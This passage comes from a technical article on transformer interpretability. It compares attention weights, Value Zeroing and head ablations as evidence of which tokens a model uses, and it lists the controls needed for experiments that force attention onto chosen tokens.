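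Feed-forward networks can also amplify one part of such a mixed vector and suppress another. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) measured how much this changes the ranking of token-to-token contributions. In BERT-base, the feed-forward networks had their largest effects in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11, but the residual connections and normalisation around them partly cancelled these effects. Doubling an attention weight therefore may not double the token's influence on the layer's output.

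### Value Zeroing

*Value Zeroing*, a method from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), measures influence on the output of the whole layer. To find out how much position $i$ uses token $j$, it sets the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head and recomputes the output at $i$. The score is the cosine distance between the new output $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ and the original $\tilde{x}_i$:

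$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\, \tilde{x}_i\right)$$

The queries, keys and attention weights stay as they were. Attention knockout, by contrast, also strengthens all the other tokens.

The main test used BERT and sentences in which a single cue word determines the correct form of a hidden word. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the cue "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". BERT predicted the correct form 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% after, so it must have used the cue. Yet raw attention weights were worse than random scores at identifying the cue words. Value Zeroing was better at this than the other methods across the layers.

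The Value Zeroing scores also agreed better than the attention weights with what the model's vectors contained. The researchers measured how easily a small classifier could read the cue's grammatical number from the hidden word's vector in each layer. In fine-tuned BERT, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the Value Zeroing scores for the cue and 0.08 with the attention weights.

There is weaker evidence that the scores identify the words a prediction depends on. The researchers blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the model's confidence fell. After fine-tuning, these drops had a correlation of 0.31 with the Value Zeroing scores combined across layers. This was low, though higher than for any other method they tested (raw attention had −0.07). Neither measure is a perfect standard, because blanking out a word creates an unfamiliar input and a zero value vector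 may also be unfamiliar to the model.

Value Zeroing could still be a useful check on steering. If steering raises the attention mass on the chosen tokens but hardly raises their Value Zeroing scores, stable accuracy shows only that the steering was ineffective.

### Attention patterns that predict without being needed

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small classifiers to judge sequences of brackets. The training data fitted two different rules. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position $j$ in a sequence of length $n$, the rules are

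$$\text{equal count: } o(n) = c(n), \qquad \text{nested: } o(n) = c(n) \text{ and } o(j) \ge c(j) \text{ for all } j$$

Every training sequence satisfied both rules or neither, and all the classifiers reached at least 99% accuracy on such data. The researchers then tested them on sequences like "())(", which have equal counts but aren't nested. They counted "no" as the right answer, so high accuracy on these sequences meant a classifier followed the nesting rule.

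Using only ordinary sequences, they looked for heads whose attention from the final token, where the model classifies the sequence, separated the positions that break the nesting rule from those that don't. Among the 180 classifiers with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new sequences, and 68% of those that mostly followed the rule had such a head.

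A classifier's depth, width and training settings predicted its rule even better than its attention patterns did when the test classifiers were chosen at random. But when the test classifiers had combinations of depth and regularisation that the predictor had not seen, these settings did no better than chance, while the attention patterns still helped.

Li and colleagues then gave every head uniform attention, without retraining. Accuracy on ordinary sequences fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on the new sequences changed considerably. It fell in classifiers with heads that always favored the rule-breaking positions and rose in those with *sign-matching* heads, which favor those positions only if the sequence ends on one. The sign-matching heads thus seemed to work against the rule that their presence predicted. Using average patterns, or changing one head at a time, gave the same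 result.

This reversal appeared only when the researchers sorted heads by their behavior on the new sequences. When they sorted heads by their behavior on ordinary sequences, the sorting used for the predictions, removing the patterns tended to lower accuracy for both types of head. Also, "no" was always the right answer on the new sequences, so any edit that made a classifier output "no" more often would count as an improvement.

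They also studied 79 small language models that turn statements into questions, a text-generation task. The presence of a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary verb predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to new sentences. Flattening or averaging these heads changed accuracy on those sentences by less than one point on average. An attention pattern can evidently indicate something about what a model has learned even when removing the pattern barely changes accuracy.

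The bracket classifiers are tiny, but they show how much an ordinary test set can miss. The effects of uniform attention on the two kinds of sequence were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup routes compensate on familiar data but become unreliable on other data.

### Controls for a forcing experiment

To show that accuracy changed because of *where* the attention went, an experiment on forced attention needs at least these comparisons:

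- **Random designated tokens.** The experimenter forces attention onto an equal number of arbitrary tokens in the same text, much as Stacey and colleagues did with shuffled rationales. If this lowers accuracy just as much, the choice of words was not the cause.
- **Equal added mass.** The same multiplier moves different amounts of attention. It takes a multiplier of about 3.9 to raise designated tokens from 10% to 30%, but the same multiplier raises random tokens only from 2% to 7%. Adding 20 points to the random tokens takes a multiplier of about 14.
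- **Equal numbers of random heads.** If the experimenter steers selected heads, the comparison should use many random sets of the same size, including sets from the same layers.
- **Several strengths.** Weak steering keeps the model closer to familiar states. A fall that begins there is better evidence that the model used the lost attention than one that appears only at a multiplier of 100.
- **Held-out data.** The experimenter should choose heads, layers and strengths on one set of examples and measure accuracy on another. The bracket study is a reason to add a test set from a different distribution.

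Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied several of these controls to GPT-2 small. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words. Huang used half of the examples to find the five heads whose removal did the most harm, then tested those heads on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads had as large an effect as the selected five.

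But the selected heads also mattered for arithmetic, which has little to do with copying words. Their extra effect on copying was not clearly larger than that of random heads ($p = 0.078$), and the evidence for a difference was weaker in a larger repeat of the experiment ($p = 0.274$). Removing these heads may simply disrupt the model in general. A forcing experiment can check for this by adding a second task where the designated words are irrelevant.

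Accuracy was a poor measure in both tasks. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so its confidence could drop a lot without changing an answer. It got none of the arithmetic right, so its accuracy there could not fall. The log-probability of the right answer still changed in both tasks.

Huang also found a mistake in existing code for removing attention heads. The code zeroed part of the attention output after the model had already mixed the heads together. The effects measured with this code had a correlation of 0.057 with those of removing the heads correctly, and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Steering code needs a similar check, for instance that each edited row of attention weights still sums to 1 and that the chosen tokens gained the intended amount of attention.
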